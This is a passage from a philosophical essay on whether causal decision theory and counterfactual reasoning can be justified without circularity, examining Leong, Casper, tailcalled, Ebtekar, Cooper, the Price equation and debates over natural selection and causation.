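Leong often seems to use this wider sense, in which considering any unrealised possibility counts as counterfactual thinking. His argument is much stronger on this reading, since it's hard to imagine how anyone could choose without considering options she won't take. But followers of EDT consider such options too, so the argument gives no reason to prefer CDT's formula.

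### Justifying counterfactuals and understanding them

Leong's official thesis is that counterfactuals only make sense from within a counterfactual perspective. That is a claim about understanding, whereas the six steps are about justification. Leong raises this objection himself in a footnote to the prize announcement. Nobody can show that memory is reliable without using memory, for example, but it doesn't follow that the word "memory" is impossible to explain.

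He replies that we could manipulate the right symbols without a concept of counterfactuals, but we wouldn't understand what we were doing. He says we couldn't even describe the process without phrases like "if given string of symbols s, do y". This example is weak, because an instruction like "if the light is red, stop" only covers what drivers should do when the light is red, and doesn't involve any claim about what would have happened if a green light had been red.

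He adds that counterfactuals are a system for performing well over a variety of circumstances, so their purpose is itself counterfactual. This argument is more persuasive but supports a narrower conclusion. It may be impossible to explain what counterfactuals are for without using one, even if it is possible to explain what a particular counterfactual means without doing so.

### The agency theory of causation

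Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 agency theory of causation faced a similar charge. According to the theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. An obvious objection is that "bringing about" already means causing, so the theory defines causation in terms of itself.

Their answer relied on a comparison with colour. According to one traditional account, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. This account is useful only if people can learn what "looks red" means without already having a definition of "red". Children can learn it when somebody points at tomatoes and fire engines. Menzies and Price argued that we learn in a similarly direct way what it is to bring something about, because we all have experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price later recalled that they had considered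 four common objections to the agency theory and found none stronger than a parallel objection to this account of colour.

In *The practical arrow*, Price also explains why he thinks the agent's point of view matters. He imagines an invisible angel who watches a woman in Berlin choose a doughnut. If only people who grew up in Berlin choose that kind, the angel learns that she grew up there. But the woman can't sensibly choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin. Price finds the same idea in a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey, who wrote that our present choices can be signs of the past to other people but not to us as we make them. Menzies and Price called probabilities assessed from this point of view "agent probabilities". If Cheryl deliberately chose to eat a banana, the agent probability of a migraine would stay the same, even though a colleague who saw her eating it might expect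 her to get a migraine.

Some philosophers doubt that causal concepts depend this much on agency. Price quotes Michael Dummett, who imagined intelligent trees that could observe the world but never act on it. Dummett thought the trees could have some concept of cause, though it would differ from ours. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that our experience of agency can't account for all the conditions under which we talk about causes.

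Even if Menzies and Price are right, they have answered only the charge about understanding. A child who knocks over a tower of bricks may learn what it is to bring something about without first defining "cause", but she doesn't learn from this whether she should two-box. We would still need an argument that agents ought to decide by the effects of their acts, and that argument could be circular even if everyone understood all the words in it.

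### Assuming a conclusion and using a rule

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of circular argument. An argument is premise-circular if one of its premises is the conclusion, or if nobody would have reason to accept that premise without already accepting the conclusion. "This newspaper is reliable, because it says so and whatever it says is true" is an example. An argument is rule-circular if its premises don't include the conclusion, but the step from premises to conclusion uses the rule that the argument is meant to justify.

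The usual example of a rule-circular argument is a defence of induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. The defence is that induction has mostly worked so far, so it will mostly work in future. The premise is about the past, and inferring the future from it is itself an induction. James Van Cleve argued in the 1980s that such an argument can justify its conclusion if induction is in fact reliable. Paul Boghossian has defended rule-circular arguments for basic rules of logic.

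tailcalled's argument for deploying a program that follows CDT could be circular in either way. If "better" means "better by CDT's formula", then the claim that CDT's act is always the better one is true by definition, and anyone who doubts CDT will doubt that this is what "better" should mean. The argument is then premise-circular. Alternatively, a deployer might use CDT to choose between two programs without ever stating that CDT is correct, and find that it favours the program that follows CDT. That would be rule-circular.

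Leong's argument doesn't clearly separate premise-circularity from rule-circularity. An agent that lists the possible worlds and uses the list to evaluate itself is closer to rule-circularity, because it needn't assume that its list is correct. But this more charitable reading helps only if rule-circular arguments can provide some justification, which their critics challenge with a simple test.

### Can rival rules support themselves?

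Suppose someone expects the future to be unlike the past. Her rule has nearly always failed, so by her rule it should work next time. Her argument has the same form as the defence of induction but supports the opposite rule.

Leong's exploding world passes the same test. An agent that believes publishing any post would end the world never publishes one. It expects a more ordinary agent to publish and destroy the world, so it believes its own crazy counterfactual is the only thing keeping everyone alive. Because it never publishes, it never finds out that it is wrong.

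CDT and EDT can also each support themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deployer who followed CDT chose the program that confesses, and the deployer who followed EDT chose the one that stays silent.

| Rule | How it supports itself | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The future will be like the past | It has worked so far, so it will work next time | A long run of failures |
| The future will be unlike the past | It has failed so far, so it will work next time | Nothing while it keeps failing, by its own standard |
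| The world would end if I published | Agents who believe this don't publish, so the world survives | Publishing once |
| CDT | The confessing program gets a shorter sentence whatever the other program does | No result of the game that EDT wouldn't also lead us to expect |
| EDT | The silent program is a sign of a shorter sentence | No result of the game that CDT wouldn't also lead us to expect |

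A rule's ability to support itself is weak evidence for it, because absurd rules can support themselves too. Leong told a commenter on the prize announcement that he had never said all circular arguments were valid. The commenter replied that something must then distinguish the good ones from the bad, and that perhaps this something provides all the justification. Leong had admitted in his earlier post that he had almost no idea how to handle circular justification in general.

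The extra factor might be experience. Leong suggests that agents can learn how to model their environment by acting and then checking their predictions. This would eliminate many crazy counterfactuals, as long as the agent sometimes tries the act or sees somebody similar try it. But it wouldn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. Both deployers expect about five years in prison if they install the confessing program and about one year if they install the silent one, because each knows that their own counterpart thinks as they do. They disagree about whether this is a reason to install the silent program, and they can't resolve that disagreement by looking at past prison sentences.

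Another candidate, from Boghossian, restricts the defence to rules that we must follow to have certain concepts at all. Someone who accepts "if it's raining, the grass is wet" and "it's raining", but sees no reason to conclude that the grass is wet, arguably doesn't understand "if". Similarly, an agent that never considers unrealised options arguably doesn't understand what a choice is, so Leong could defend considering them in this way. But followers of EDT plainly understand what a choice is, so the restriction would protect comparing options without giving CDT any special protection.

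### A causal reason to install a non-causal program

Leong found a concrete case after talking with the AI researcher Stephen Casper. In *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, Casper argues that questions in decision theory are really about which source code an agent should be running. As Leong describes it in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses CDT to choose the code for an agent inside it. This person finds that the agent should run FDT.

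In Newcomb's problem, she reasons the same way as the deployer whose code was public. Her choice of code influences what the predictor puts in the box, so CDT recommends installing the program that one-boxes.

Leong asks whether this defeats itself, since concluding that CDT was a mistake may give us reason to distrust its recommendation to use FDT. He answers with reflective equilibrium, a method in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. We have to reason from somewhere, so we start with CDT. We then notice that FDT recommends itself and CDT doesn't, so we replace CDT with FDT. Leong calls this a plausible way to proceed, but grants that we might resolve the inconsistency differently if we held other assumptions fixed.

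Casper wasn't much troubled by the worry, because he thought no decision theory worth having always recommends itself. "Mind police" could punish any agent that uses it. Leong conceded the point. Another commenter described a being called Alpha, who rewards only agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet because it comes first. Everyone who meets Alpha has reason to become such an agent, but nobody thinks this makes choosing alphabetically rational. The commenter concluded that the most useful algorithm to have can differ from the most rational one.

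If that is right, CDT can recommend installing a one-boxing program without undermining itself, just as it can recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box while implying that the later choice to one-box is a mistake. Reflective equilibrium requires us to give up CDT only if we also think a good decision theory should recommend its own adoption in cases like Newcomb's problem, and a defender of CDT can reject that assumption.

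It also matters that Casper's chooser is outside the universe, because her choice of code comes before every prediction and can influence all of them. An engineer inside the universe can't influence a prediction that somebody made last year. If she follows CDT, she will want a program that one-boxes when the predictor reads its code after installation and two-boxes when the prediction came earlier. The commenter calls this algorithm "Son-of-CDT". When the prediction came before installation, it earns $1,000 more than FDT would with the same box contents. CDT therefore recommends FDT only to someone who can act before every prediction, which no engineer can do.

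Leong noticed part of this problem. He wrote to Casper that we need some justification for caring what a chooser outside the universe would do, since nobody is in that situation. He suggested that we are extending a familiar case, in which a programmer sets a robot's code before sending it out into many different circumstances. But the programmer is inside the universe too, and someone may already have made predictions about her robot.

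Even the outside chooser might not pick FDT. Another commenter imagined predictors who strand people in the desert and then offer to rescue them if they promise a tenth of their yearly income. These predictors would target FDT agents, who keep such promises unless they recognise the trick, and leave CDT agents alone, because a CDT agent wouldn't pay once it was safe. Honest rescuers, who find people already stranded and ask for the same share, would also prefer agents who keep their promises, so they might abandon a CDT agent. The best program therefore depends on how common each kind of predictor is. Casper agreed that this was a hard question but considered it technical rather than philosophical.

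Reflective equilibrium can therefore lead two careful people who start with CDT to different decision theories. One may be surest that an agent should end up with the million, and switch to FDT. The other may be surest that a prediction can't make a choice rational if the choice can't affect the prediction. She may then keep CDT, while happily installing one-boxing programs in her machines. Both can make their views consistent, and each can explain why she thinks the other went wrong.

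## The view that natural selection explains causal decision-making without recommending it

Both of these people still ask which theory an agent should follow. Near the end of *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled puts that question aside. tailcalled suggests we can simply say that agents with causal decision processes replicate more, and so became common, instead of saying that agents do better if they adopt such processes.

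### From a recommendation to a description

Suppose that a thousand generations ago, 10% of the foxes on an island decided causally. In every generation since, those that decided causally left more cubs on average than the others, and now 95% of the island's foxes decide causally. This account refers only to foxes that existed and the cubs they actually had. It therefore doesn't require imagining how a fox would have fared with a different decision procedure, which is the step Leong argued was circular.

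tailcalled adds that the description stays true whatever the reason for the extra cubs. Perhaps a gene for deciding causally happened to sit next to a gene for resisting mange, and the causal foxes spread because they were healthier. They would still have replicated more and become common.

But someone who asks why causal foxes are common probably wants to know whether deciding causally helped them, and a list of births doesn't show that. As "a causally oriented agent", tailcalled finds it more enlightening to say that the agents spread because of how they decided, but concedes that Leong's circularity may come back a bit here.

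### How evolution compares decision procedures

tailcalled's deployer imagined different code inside a boundary and asked what would happen outside it. tailcalled calls this way of dividing an agent from the world a Cartesian frame, and points out that the right frame depends on who is choosing. tailcalled can drink the tea on tailcalled's own table. Someone in another building who believed that they could drink it would have made a mistake about their options.

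On this view, evolution also has a frame, centred on genes. The deployer will install only one program, so she has to imagine what the others would do. Evolution involves no such imagining, because organisms with slightly different DNA all live in the same world and some leave more offspring than others, as if F and G were both running, each in a different body.

tailcalled says that evolution finds "something resembling true counterfactuals" in this way. "Resembling" is the right word, because no two foxes live the same life. What happened to a fox with one gene is only a guide to what would have happened to her neighbour if the neighbour had carried it.

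tailcalled then applies the earlier argument to this process. If the best program to deploy acts as if it followed CDT, then a process that filters organisms by the consequences of their genes should tend to leave organisms that act that way. Our ancestors lived under the same causal laws as we do, so this is probably why we have counterfactuals. tailcalled expects AI systems to reason causally for similar reasons.

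This view also relies on the argument's assumptions, including the one about isolation. But animals can often read each other's fear or anger, so an animal's inner workings can affect how others treat it before it acts.

The frame now has a different origin. The deployer starts from a belief that she can influence the world by choosing code, which Leong can ask her to justify, whereas evolution has no beliefs. tailcalled thinks evolution's frame is just a fundamental property of the universe, though the footnote to this claim begins "I think?". The claim is based on an argument from physics that causation is real while people made up counterfactuals.

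### Ebtekar's sketch

tailcalled says little about how selection could produce an animal that compares options in the first place. The researcher Aram Ebtekar sketched an answer in a forum post about an article he wrote with Marcus Hutter, *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024). The article's mathematics is about how causal structure and records of the past can arise in simple reversible systems. It discusses evolution and agency only informally at the end, so what follows is a sketch and not a theorem.

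Ebtekar points out that if physics is deterministic, the present state of the universe already fixes what everyone will do, and the acts that an agent considers and rejects were never going to happen. The puzzle is that the world is still full of agents whose acts serve their future well-being. To explain them, he treats an agent as a deterministic algorithm that its genes encode.

The earliest algorithms are instincts, such as "always do A" or "always do B", which arise through random variation. If B brings higher rewards, selection favours the animals that do B. A fish that darts away from every shadow, for instance, may leave more young than one that ignores shadows.

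In a more complex environment, an animal would need a separate instinct for each situation, and the list would soon become too long to store. If 40 features of the surroundings matter, and each can be present or absent, there are 2⁴⁰ possible situations, or about 1.1 trillion, while the human genome has only about 3 billion letters. Selection also couldn't have corrected most of these instincts, because most of the situations would never have come up.

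An algorithm that works out a response on the spot can then succeed where a list can't. Ebtekar's algorithm simulates the results of being an agent that responds to the present situation with A, then the results of being one that responds with B. It can't change which kind of agent it is, but it prefers the results of B, so it does B.

This process can be entirely deterministic. A chess program that always plays the same move in a given position still evaluates many moves it will never play. Ebtekar thinks free will is this process of considering several options and producing the one with the preferred outcome, so he sees no conflict between choice and determinism.

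But his wording doesn't specify what the simulation should hold fixed. Suppose the algorithm faces Newcomb's problem and simulates being an agent that takes one box. If the simulation also includes the predictor having foreseen this, it ends with a million dollars, and the algorithm will one-box. The algorithm follows CDT only if it holds the box's contents fixed while varying the act. The two kinds of simulation agree as long as being a certain kind of agent affects the outcome only through the agent's acts, which is tailcalled's isolation assumption.

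Ebtekar chose CDT because it's the easiest theory to analyse. He doesn't claim that it's always the best, and he grants that selection may well work against CDT agents in settings with Newcomb-like problems.

### Cooper's derivation of decision theory

William S. Cooper of the University of California, Berkeley, began a more ambitious project decades earlier, arguing in 1987 that selection for the largest expected number of offspring leads to choices that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. In *The Evolution of Reason* (2001), he tried to derive decision theory from population biology, the only step that matters for CDT, and then probability theory from decision theory, logic from probability theory, and mathematics from logic.

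Cooper (2001) takes that step in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Decision Logic*, starting from the branching diagrams that biologists use for the life histories of organisms. Cooper claims that a decision tree is just a branch of such a diagram. *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, by the philosopher David Miller (2009), rejects most of Cooper's conclusions but gives a helpful example of the parallel. Some members of a species have shells and others are exposed. When a predator detects them, some dig and others run. With made-up numbers, their chances might be as follows.

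| | Chance of detection | Chance of death if detected | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled, digs | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Shelled, runs | 40% | 10% | 96% |
| Exposed, digs | 30% | 40% | 88% |
| Exposed, runs | 30% | 60% | 82% |

If each type breeds true and all survivors leave the same number of offspring, the shelled runners will take over. If the types start in equal numbers, the shelled runners make up more than 99% of the population after 60 generations.

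Suppose a smuggler can use a speedboat or a dinghy, and can bluff or flee if the coastguards become suspicious. The speedboat corresponds to "shelled", the dinghy to "exposed", bluffing to "digs" and fleeing to "runs". If she cares only about avoiding capture, then by the same arithmetic she should buy the speedboat and flee.

The parallel isn't quite exact, because losing a speedboat is a bigger loss than losing a dinghy, whereas death doesn't come in degrees. Cooper therefore matches utility with expected fitness instead of survival, which also lets him speak of the fitness of a single individual.

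Cooper (2001), in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, turns the parallel into a theorem about the postulates for rational preference that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. Cooper's theorem is that organisms conform to the postulates if their choice strategies are evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that no rival strategy can spread once theirs is common.

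A simplified argument for one postulate, the sure-thing principle, gives the flavour of the derivation. Let an act f lead to the consequence f(s) in state s, and let v(f(s)) be the number of offspring that an organism has after that consequence. The expected fitness of choosing f is then

W(f) = Σ P(s) × v(f(s))

1. In a large population under constant conditions, where chance strikes each organism separately, the average number of offspring among those that choose f is close to W(f).
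2. By the replicator equation, a type that chooses acts with lower W loses ground to a type that chooses acts with higher W. A stable strategy therefore chooses the act with the highest W.
3. Suppose that f and g have the same consequences except when some event E occurs. When we subtract W(g) from W(f), the terms for all the states outside E cancel.
4. So replacing the consequences that f and g share with different shared consequences can't change which of them a stable strategy chooses.

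Many people break this principle when they face Allais's two choices. The choices differ only on 89 of 100 tickets, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. If the prizes were one and five offspring, the gamble in the first choice would yield 1.39 offspring on average. Organisms that took the guaranteed single offspring would average 0.39 fewer each time, so under these conditions they would die out.

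### Does the derivation lead to causal decision theory?

Savage's formula uses the plain probability of each state, P(s), which doesn't vary with the act, so whoever applies it must first decide what the states are. In Newcomb's problem, the formula favours two-boxing, as CDT does, if the states are "the million is in the box" and "the box is empty", but one-boxing, as EDT does, if they are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Cooper's theorem supports maximising expected utility but gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

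It also involves more counterfactuals than tailcalled's description. In the book's *Appendix* (2001), Cooper defines an organism's choice function as the act it chooses, or would choose, if faced with a given set of acts. The blog post *Reducing logic* (2004) makes the related complaint that evolution itself contains no strategies, which exist only in our descriptions of life histories. This seems too strong if it means that inherited dispositions aren't real. But the strategy "dig on sand, run on rock" can apply to an animal that never leaves the sand, so attributing it to that animal goes beyond describing what the animal did.

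### From behaviour to calculation

Cooper's theorem is about as-if behaviour. To explain why animals would actually weigh their options, he relies on a step much like Ebtekar's. As life-history trees grow more branches, selection has too many separate rules to sort through. Cooper therefore expects selection to favour individuals that can construct the part of the tree relevant to their situation. Such an individual has to identify its available acts, judge how likely their results are and attach a fitness estimate to each result.

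Cooper admits that this would hardly seem a serious possibility if it hadn't already happened in some species, notably humans. Miller replies that it hasn't happened in humans. He thinks that sensible people guess which act will turn out best, look for signs that they were wrong and guess again. If Miller is right, humans don't have the ability whose evolution Cooper tries to explain.

Miller's objection doesn't affect the theorem, since animals might behave as if they maximised expected fitness without calculating anything. But it challenges the inference from that behaviour to actual calculation, in both Ebtekar's account and Cooper's. An animal can manage without an enormous table of instincts by copying its neighbours or repeating whatever worked last time, and neither requires it to simulate the acts it rejects. So the size of the table shows that animals needed some alternative to it,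 but not that the alternative was causal reasoning.

### When the fittest choice looks irrational

The simplified derivation assumed that chance affects each organism independently. Suppose instead that some insects, which live for one year and reproduce without mating, lay their eggs either in a valley or on a hillside. Eggs in the valley survive only in dry years, and eggs on the hillside only in wet ones. Six years in ten are dry, and the weather is the same for every insect. An insect leaves three offspring if its eggs survive and none otherwise.

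An insect's expected number of offspring is 1.8 if it lays in the valley and 1.2 if it lays on the hillside. But a type that always lays in the valley dies out in the first wet year. In another type, each insect has a 60% chance of laying in the valley and a 40% chance of laying on the hillside. This type averages 1.8 offspring per insect in dry years and 1.2 in wet years, so it grows every year. Two in five of its members lay on the hillside, where they reproduce only if the year is wet, although a dry year is more likely.

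Cooper had discussed bets of this kind in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989). The economist Arthur Robson reached a similar result with a more general model in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996). He found that selection leads to expected utility maximisation in a fixed environment, but in a random one it favours a type that minds risks to single individuals less than risks that strike everyone together. This preference conflicts with expected utility theory. The philosopher Samir Okasha concludes in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* that evolution is most strongly linked to alternatives to expected utility theory.

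A defender of expected utility could answer that the insects' utility is their share of the next generation, not their number of offspring. In a large population where everyone mixes 60/40, an insect in the valley has a 60% chance of having three offspring, in which case the population average is 1.8. An insect on the hillside has a 40% chance of having three, in which case the average is 1.2. The expected share is exactly average in both places, so neither choice is a mistake. A drawback of this answer is that the value of having three offspring depends on how everyone else did.

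In 1989, Cooper considered the more radical response that the classical criterion of rationality may be wrong, or at least incomplete, and that perhaps evolutionary theory should supply a better one.

### Three claims about selection and rationality

These "descriptive" views differ in how much they claim. The most modest claim is that selection explains why there are agents that decide causally. Ebtekar and tailcalled both propose such explanations, and Leong also accepts this claim.

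A stronger claim is that selection explains why we trust causal reasoning. When Cheryl hears that bananas don't cause her migraines, she takes this as a good reason to eat one, perhaps because her ancestors gained from reasoning that way. tailcalled comes closest to this claim, tracing both human decision theory and the fact that we have counterfactuals at all to evolution. Here it matters whether causal deciders spread because of how they decided. If causal reasoning spread only because it was inherited along with resistance to mange, its history would explain why we trust it without suggesting that we should.

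The strongest claim is that rationality is whatever selection favours. Cooper defends it in his book, writing that "Evolution is the law giver." Miller reports that Cooper contrasts reasoning with flight. We need aerodynamics as well as the evolution of wings to explain how birds fly, but Cooper thinks we need only evolution to explain reasoning, because there are no separate laws of logic. tailcalled's account looks more like the usual explanation of flight, with the causal structure of the world in place of aerodynamics. On this account, causal deciders spread because their reasoning fits that structure.

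Ebtekar makes a more cautious version of the strongest claim, proposing that a theory of rational agency should rest on an idealised notion of what natural selection favours. He also asks what would happen to rationality if a superintelligent AI were too powerful to face selection, and whether its training could take selection's place.

Accepting the strongest claim could easily mean giving up CDT. If selection works against CDT agents wherever Newcomb-like problems are common, as Ebtekar allows, deciding causally is irrational there by this standard. Idealising selection doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose whether the ideal environment contains predictors, and that choice could determine which decision theory counts as rational.

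## Whether the account from natural selection avoids counterfactuals

Leong asked for a description of evolution that doesn't use counterfactuals. The best candidate is the bare statement that causal deciders left more offspring and became common. Biologists have an equation that shows how much of evolution can be described this way.

### Counting offspring

George Price (not the philosopher Huw Price) published the equation in 1970. It applies to any trait that we can put a number on:

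w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is its number of offspring, and a bar means an average. Let z be 1 for an animal that decides causally and 0 for one that doesn't. Then z̄ is the share of causal deciders among the parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that share from parents to offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It's positive if parents with the trait leave more offspring than average. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes the covariance term as an abstract expression of natural selection. The last term covers everything else, including changes during transmission from parent to offspring.

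Suppose that 50 causal deciders leave 3 offspring each, 50 other animals leave 1 each, and all offspring decide the same way as their parents. The average number of offspring is 2. The average of w × z is 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the last term is zero. The share of causal deciders therefore rises by 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%. A head count gives the same answer, since 150 of the 200 offspring are causal deciders. If one in ten of the causal deciders' offspring failed to inherit the trait, the last term would be −0.15 and the share would rise only to 67.5%.

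This calculation doesn't depend on what would have happened to any animal under other circumstances. The equation would hold even if a lottery had assigned the offspring. Okasha and Otsuka call it "simply a statistical identity" in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*.

### The linked gene

Suppose that all 50 causal deciders also carried a gene for resisting a disease, next to the gene for deciding causally on the same chromosome. Deciding causally did not affect how many offspring any animal left. The other 50 animals left only 1 offspring each because the disease killed the rest of their young. The covariance is still 0.5, and the share of causal deciders still rises to 75%.

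The two stories differ for animals that carry one gene without the other. The table gives the number of offspring each type would leave.

| | If deciding causally did all the work | If resistance did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, resistant | 3 | 3 |
| Causal, not resistant | 3 | 1 |
| Not causal, resistant | 1 | 3 |
| Not causal, not resistant | 1 | 1 |

The population contained only the types in the top and bottom rows. The columns differ only in the other rows, which describe animals that never existed. So when we add "because of how they decided" to the record of births, we seem to be adding a counterfactual.

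The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such cases in 1984, using a child's toy. Balls of several sizes sit in a closed tube, above a series of plates with smaller and smaller holes. All balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When the child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls got through the holes by being small, not by being green. If causal deciders were selected only because of their resistance, there was selection of causal deciders but no selection for deciding causally.

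The missing combinations of genes sometimes arise naturally. Chromosomes exchange pieces when animals produce eggs and sperm, so eventually some animals would inherit one gene without the other. A biologist could count their offspring, and the result would be a fact about actual animals. But to conclude anything about the original 100, she has to assume that they would have fared similarly with the same combinations.

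### Two meanings of fitness

Fitness cannot explain why causal deciders spread if it is defined as the actual number of offspring. Saying that they spread because they were fitter would then mean only that they left more offspring because they left more offspring.

Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed in 1979 that fitness is instead a propensity, a tendency to leave a certain number of offspring in a given environment. On this view, the claim that a type spread because it was fitter is informative and could be false, since the less fit type sometimes spreads by luck.

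However, we usually explain a propensity by saying what would happen under certain conditions. A sugar lump that nobody ever puts in tea is soluble because it would dissolve if somebody did. So propensities provide an explanation, but they seem to bring counterfactuals back.

One could reply that chances are basic facts of physics and that counterfactuals derive from them. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, develops a method of this kind. To find out what would have happened if A had been true, we go back to the latest time when A and not-A both had a reasonable chance, ideally close to 50%, and look at the probability of each outcome given A and the relevant facts up to that time. Like Leong, Fernandes justifies a way of evaluating counterfactuals by what they are for. A method that only matched our intuitions wouldn't explain why we should care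 about counterfactuals.

The method is easy to apply to genes. Suppose a vixen has the genes for deciding causally and for resistance on one chromosome, and neither gene on the other. Just before she produces an egg, her cub has a one-half chance of inheriting the gene for deciding causally, so this is a natural time to rewind to. But a cub that inherits this gene will probably inherit resistance too. By this method, "If this cub had inherited the gene for deciding causally, it would have had more young" is therefore true even if resistance alone caused the difference.

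Fernandes designed the method for reasoning about evidence, so this isn't a mistake in it. She argues that we need a different relation for reasoning about control, and that no single kind of counterfactual can serve both purposes. Selection for a trait belongs with control, because it concerns what the trait itself contributed. So chances may be enough to make sense of fitness, but we can't use them to determine which of two linked traits mattered unless we add something about causation.

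### Is selection a cause or a summary?

Some philosophers deny that natural selection causes anything. Mohan Matthen, André Ariew, Denis Walsh and Tim Lewens began to defend this view in 2002. They accept that individual animals starve, mate and get eaten, and that these events have causes. But they think "natural selection" names a statistical pattern in the results, much as life expectancy summarises deaths without causing them. Their opponents include Sober, who compares selection to a force, and Roberta Millstein, who regards it as a causal process at the level of populations.

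On the statistical view, "natural selection made causal deciders common" no longer attributes an effect to selection, so it is easier to say without counterfactuals. But we can still ask whether a particular fox had more cubs because she decided causally or because she was resistant, so the difficulty about linked genes still arises when we explain individual lives.

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, shows how a summary can turn into a causal claim. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives it from the simple rule for splitting a change in a product into two parts. In our example, an animal's number of offspring is 1 + 2z, and the average is 2. Suppose that food is limited, so in the next generation causal deciders leave 2.5 offspring each and the others leave 0.5. An animal's number of offspring is now 0.5 + 2z. Since 75% of the animals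 are causal deciders, the average is 2 again. The total change of zero splits as follows:

0 = 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 1) = 0.5 − 0.5

Fisher attributed the first part, a gain of 0.5, to natural selection, and the second, a loss of 0.5, to changes in everything else. Frank points out that the split is purely descriptive. It becomes a causal claim when we treat the 0.5 as the gain that selection would have produced if everything else had stayed the same. Other biologists rejected Fisher's interpretation but found no fault in the algebra. Frank thinks that causal interpretation almost always has a subjective component.

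Okasha and Otsuka reach a similar conclusion about the Price equation. Its terms have a causal meaning only if we make substantial assumptions about what causes what, which we can write as a causal model. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that they set aside hidden common causes for simplicity and introduce a poorly supported account of counterfactuals. He would express the causal content with partial derivatives, which measure how fast the result changes as one quantity changes and the others stay fixed. That may be a better account, but we still can't work out the derivative for either gene from the births of our 100 animals, because no two of them differ in only one of the genes.

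### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used this kind of gap to attack the theory of natural selection itself. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Biologists want to say there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, but the animals whose hearts pumped were the same ones whose hearts thumped.

To separate the traits, we have to ask what would have happened to animals whose hearts did one without the other. A breeder can consider such animals when she decides what to breed for, but natural selection has no mind, and animals that never existed can't affect which animals survive. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini allowed that a law of nature could also separate the traits, but they thought no suitable law exists, because whether a trait helps depends so much on circumstances. They concluded that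 natural selection can't explain why animals have the traits they do.

Sober replied that two traits can be perfectly correlated in a population and still have different effects. The holes in his toy let balls through by size instead of colour, even though the toy has no mind and even if nobody ever puts a large green ball into it. Similarly, an animal's heart delivers oxygen to its muscles by pumping, not by thumping. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar reply in a review of the book. We also don't need a law that pumping blood helps every creature everywhere, as long as it helped the animals in question.

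These replies seem right about hearts. They also show that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were right that a list of survivors and their traits doesn't settle which traits were selected for. The replies use causation to settle it. If resistance kept the young alive, it did so whether or not anybody ever considers a resistant animal that doesn't decide causally.

However, two traits don't always differ in their effects. For example, if EDT and CDT always lead to the same acts and use the same resources, there is no selection for either one over the other.

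### Causation first, counterfactuals second

In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled takes causation to be part of the world and counterfactuals to be something we made up. This follows the order of Pearl's models, where the causal rules come first and a counterfactual is a question about an altered copy of the system. On this view, the disease and the animals' immune systems existed in the world, and the two middle rows of the table are only what we calculate from them.

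Whether this avoids the circle depends on what causation is. On the interventionist account that Williams (2022) discusses in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, "temperature causes pressure" means that some possible intervention on a system's temperature is accompanied by a systematic change in its pressure. If that is what causation means, the account from natural selection still relies on counterfactuals.

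Other accounts of causation don't use counterfactuals. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe held that a causal interaction is a transfer of some conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. This works well for billiard balls but badly for the linked gene. Resistance keeps young animals alive by preventing disease, and it's hard to see what energy passes from a disease that never took hold to an animal that stayed healthy. When a resistant causal decider catches a rabbit, the transfer of energy is the same whichever of her traits we credit.

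Instead of a definition, tailcalled offers an argument that causation is real, based on entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe. If we toss 100 coins, only one arrangement has all heads, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have exactly 50 heads, so all heads has much lower entropy. The entropy of the universe has been rising since the Big Bang. The argument runs roughly as follows:

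1. The laws of physics work equally well in both directions, so they don't by themselves show that earlier events produce later ones.
2. If the universe had instead started from its final state and run backwards, that state would have to be one of the very few that lead back to low entropy.
3. If a common cause had produced both past and future, it would have to contain the whole history of the universe in advance, because tiny differences in the past lead to huge differences later. We would then have to explain where the common cause got all this information.
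4. If something had picked a history at random from all those the laws allow, entropy almost certainly wouldn't have risen steadily.
5. So the best explanation is that the universe started in a low-entropy state and that earlier states produced later ones.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks. The laws match each beginning with exactly one ending and preserve the size of any set of states, so endings that lead back to low entropy are exactly as rare as low-entropy beginnings. If rarity is a reason not to start from the end, it is also a reason not to start from the beginning.

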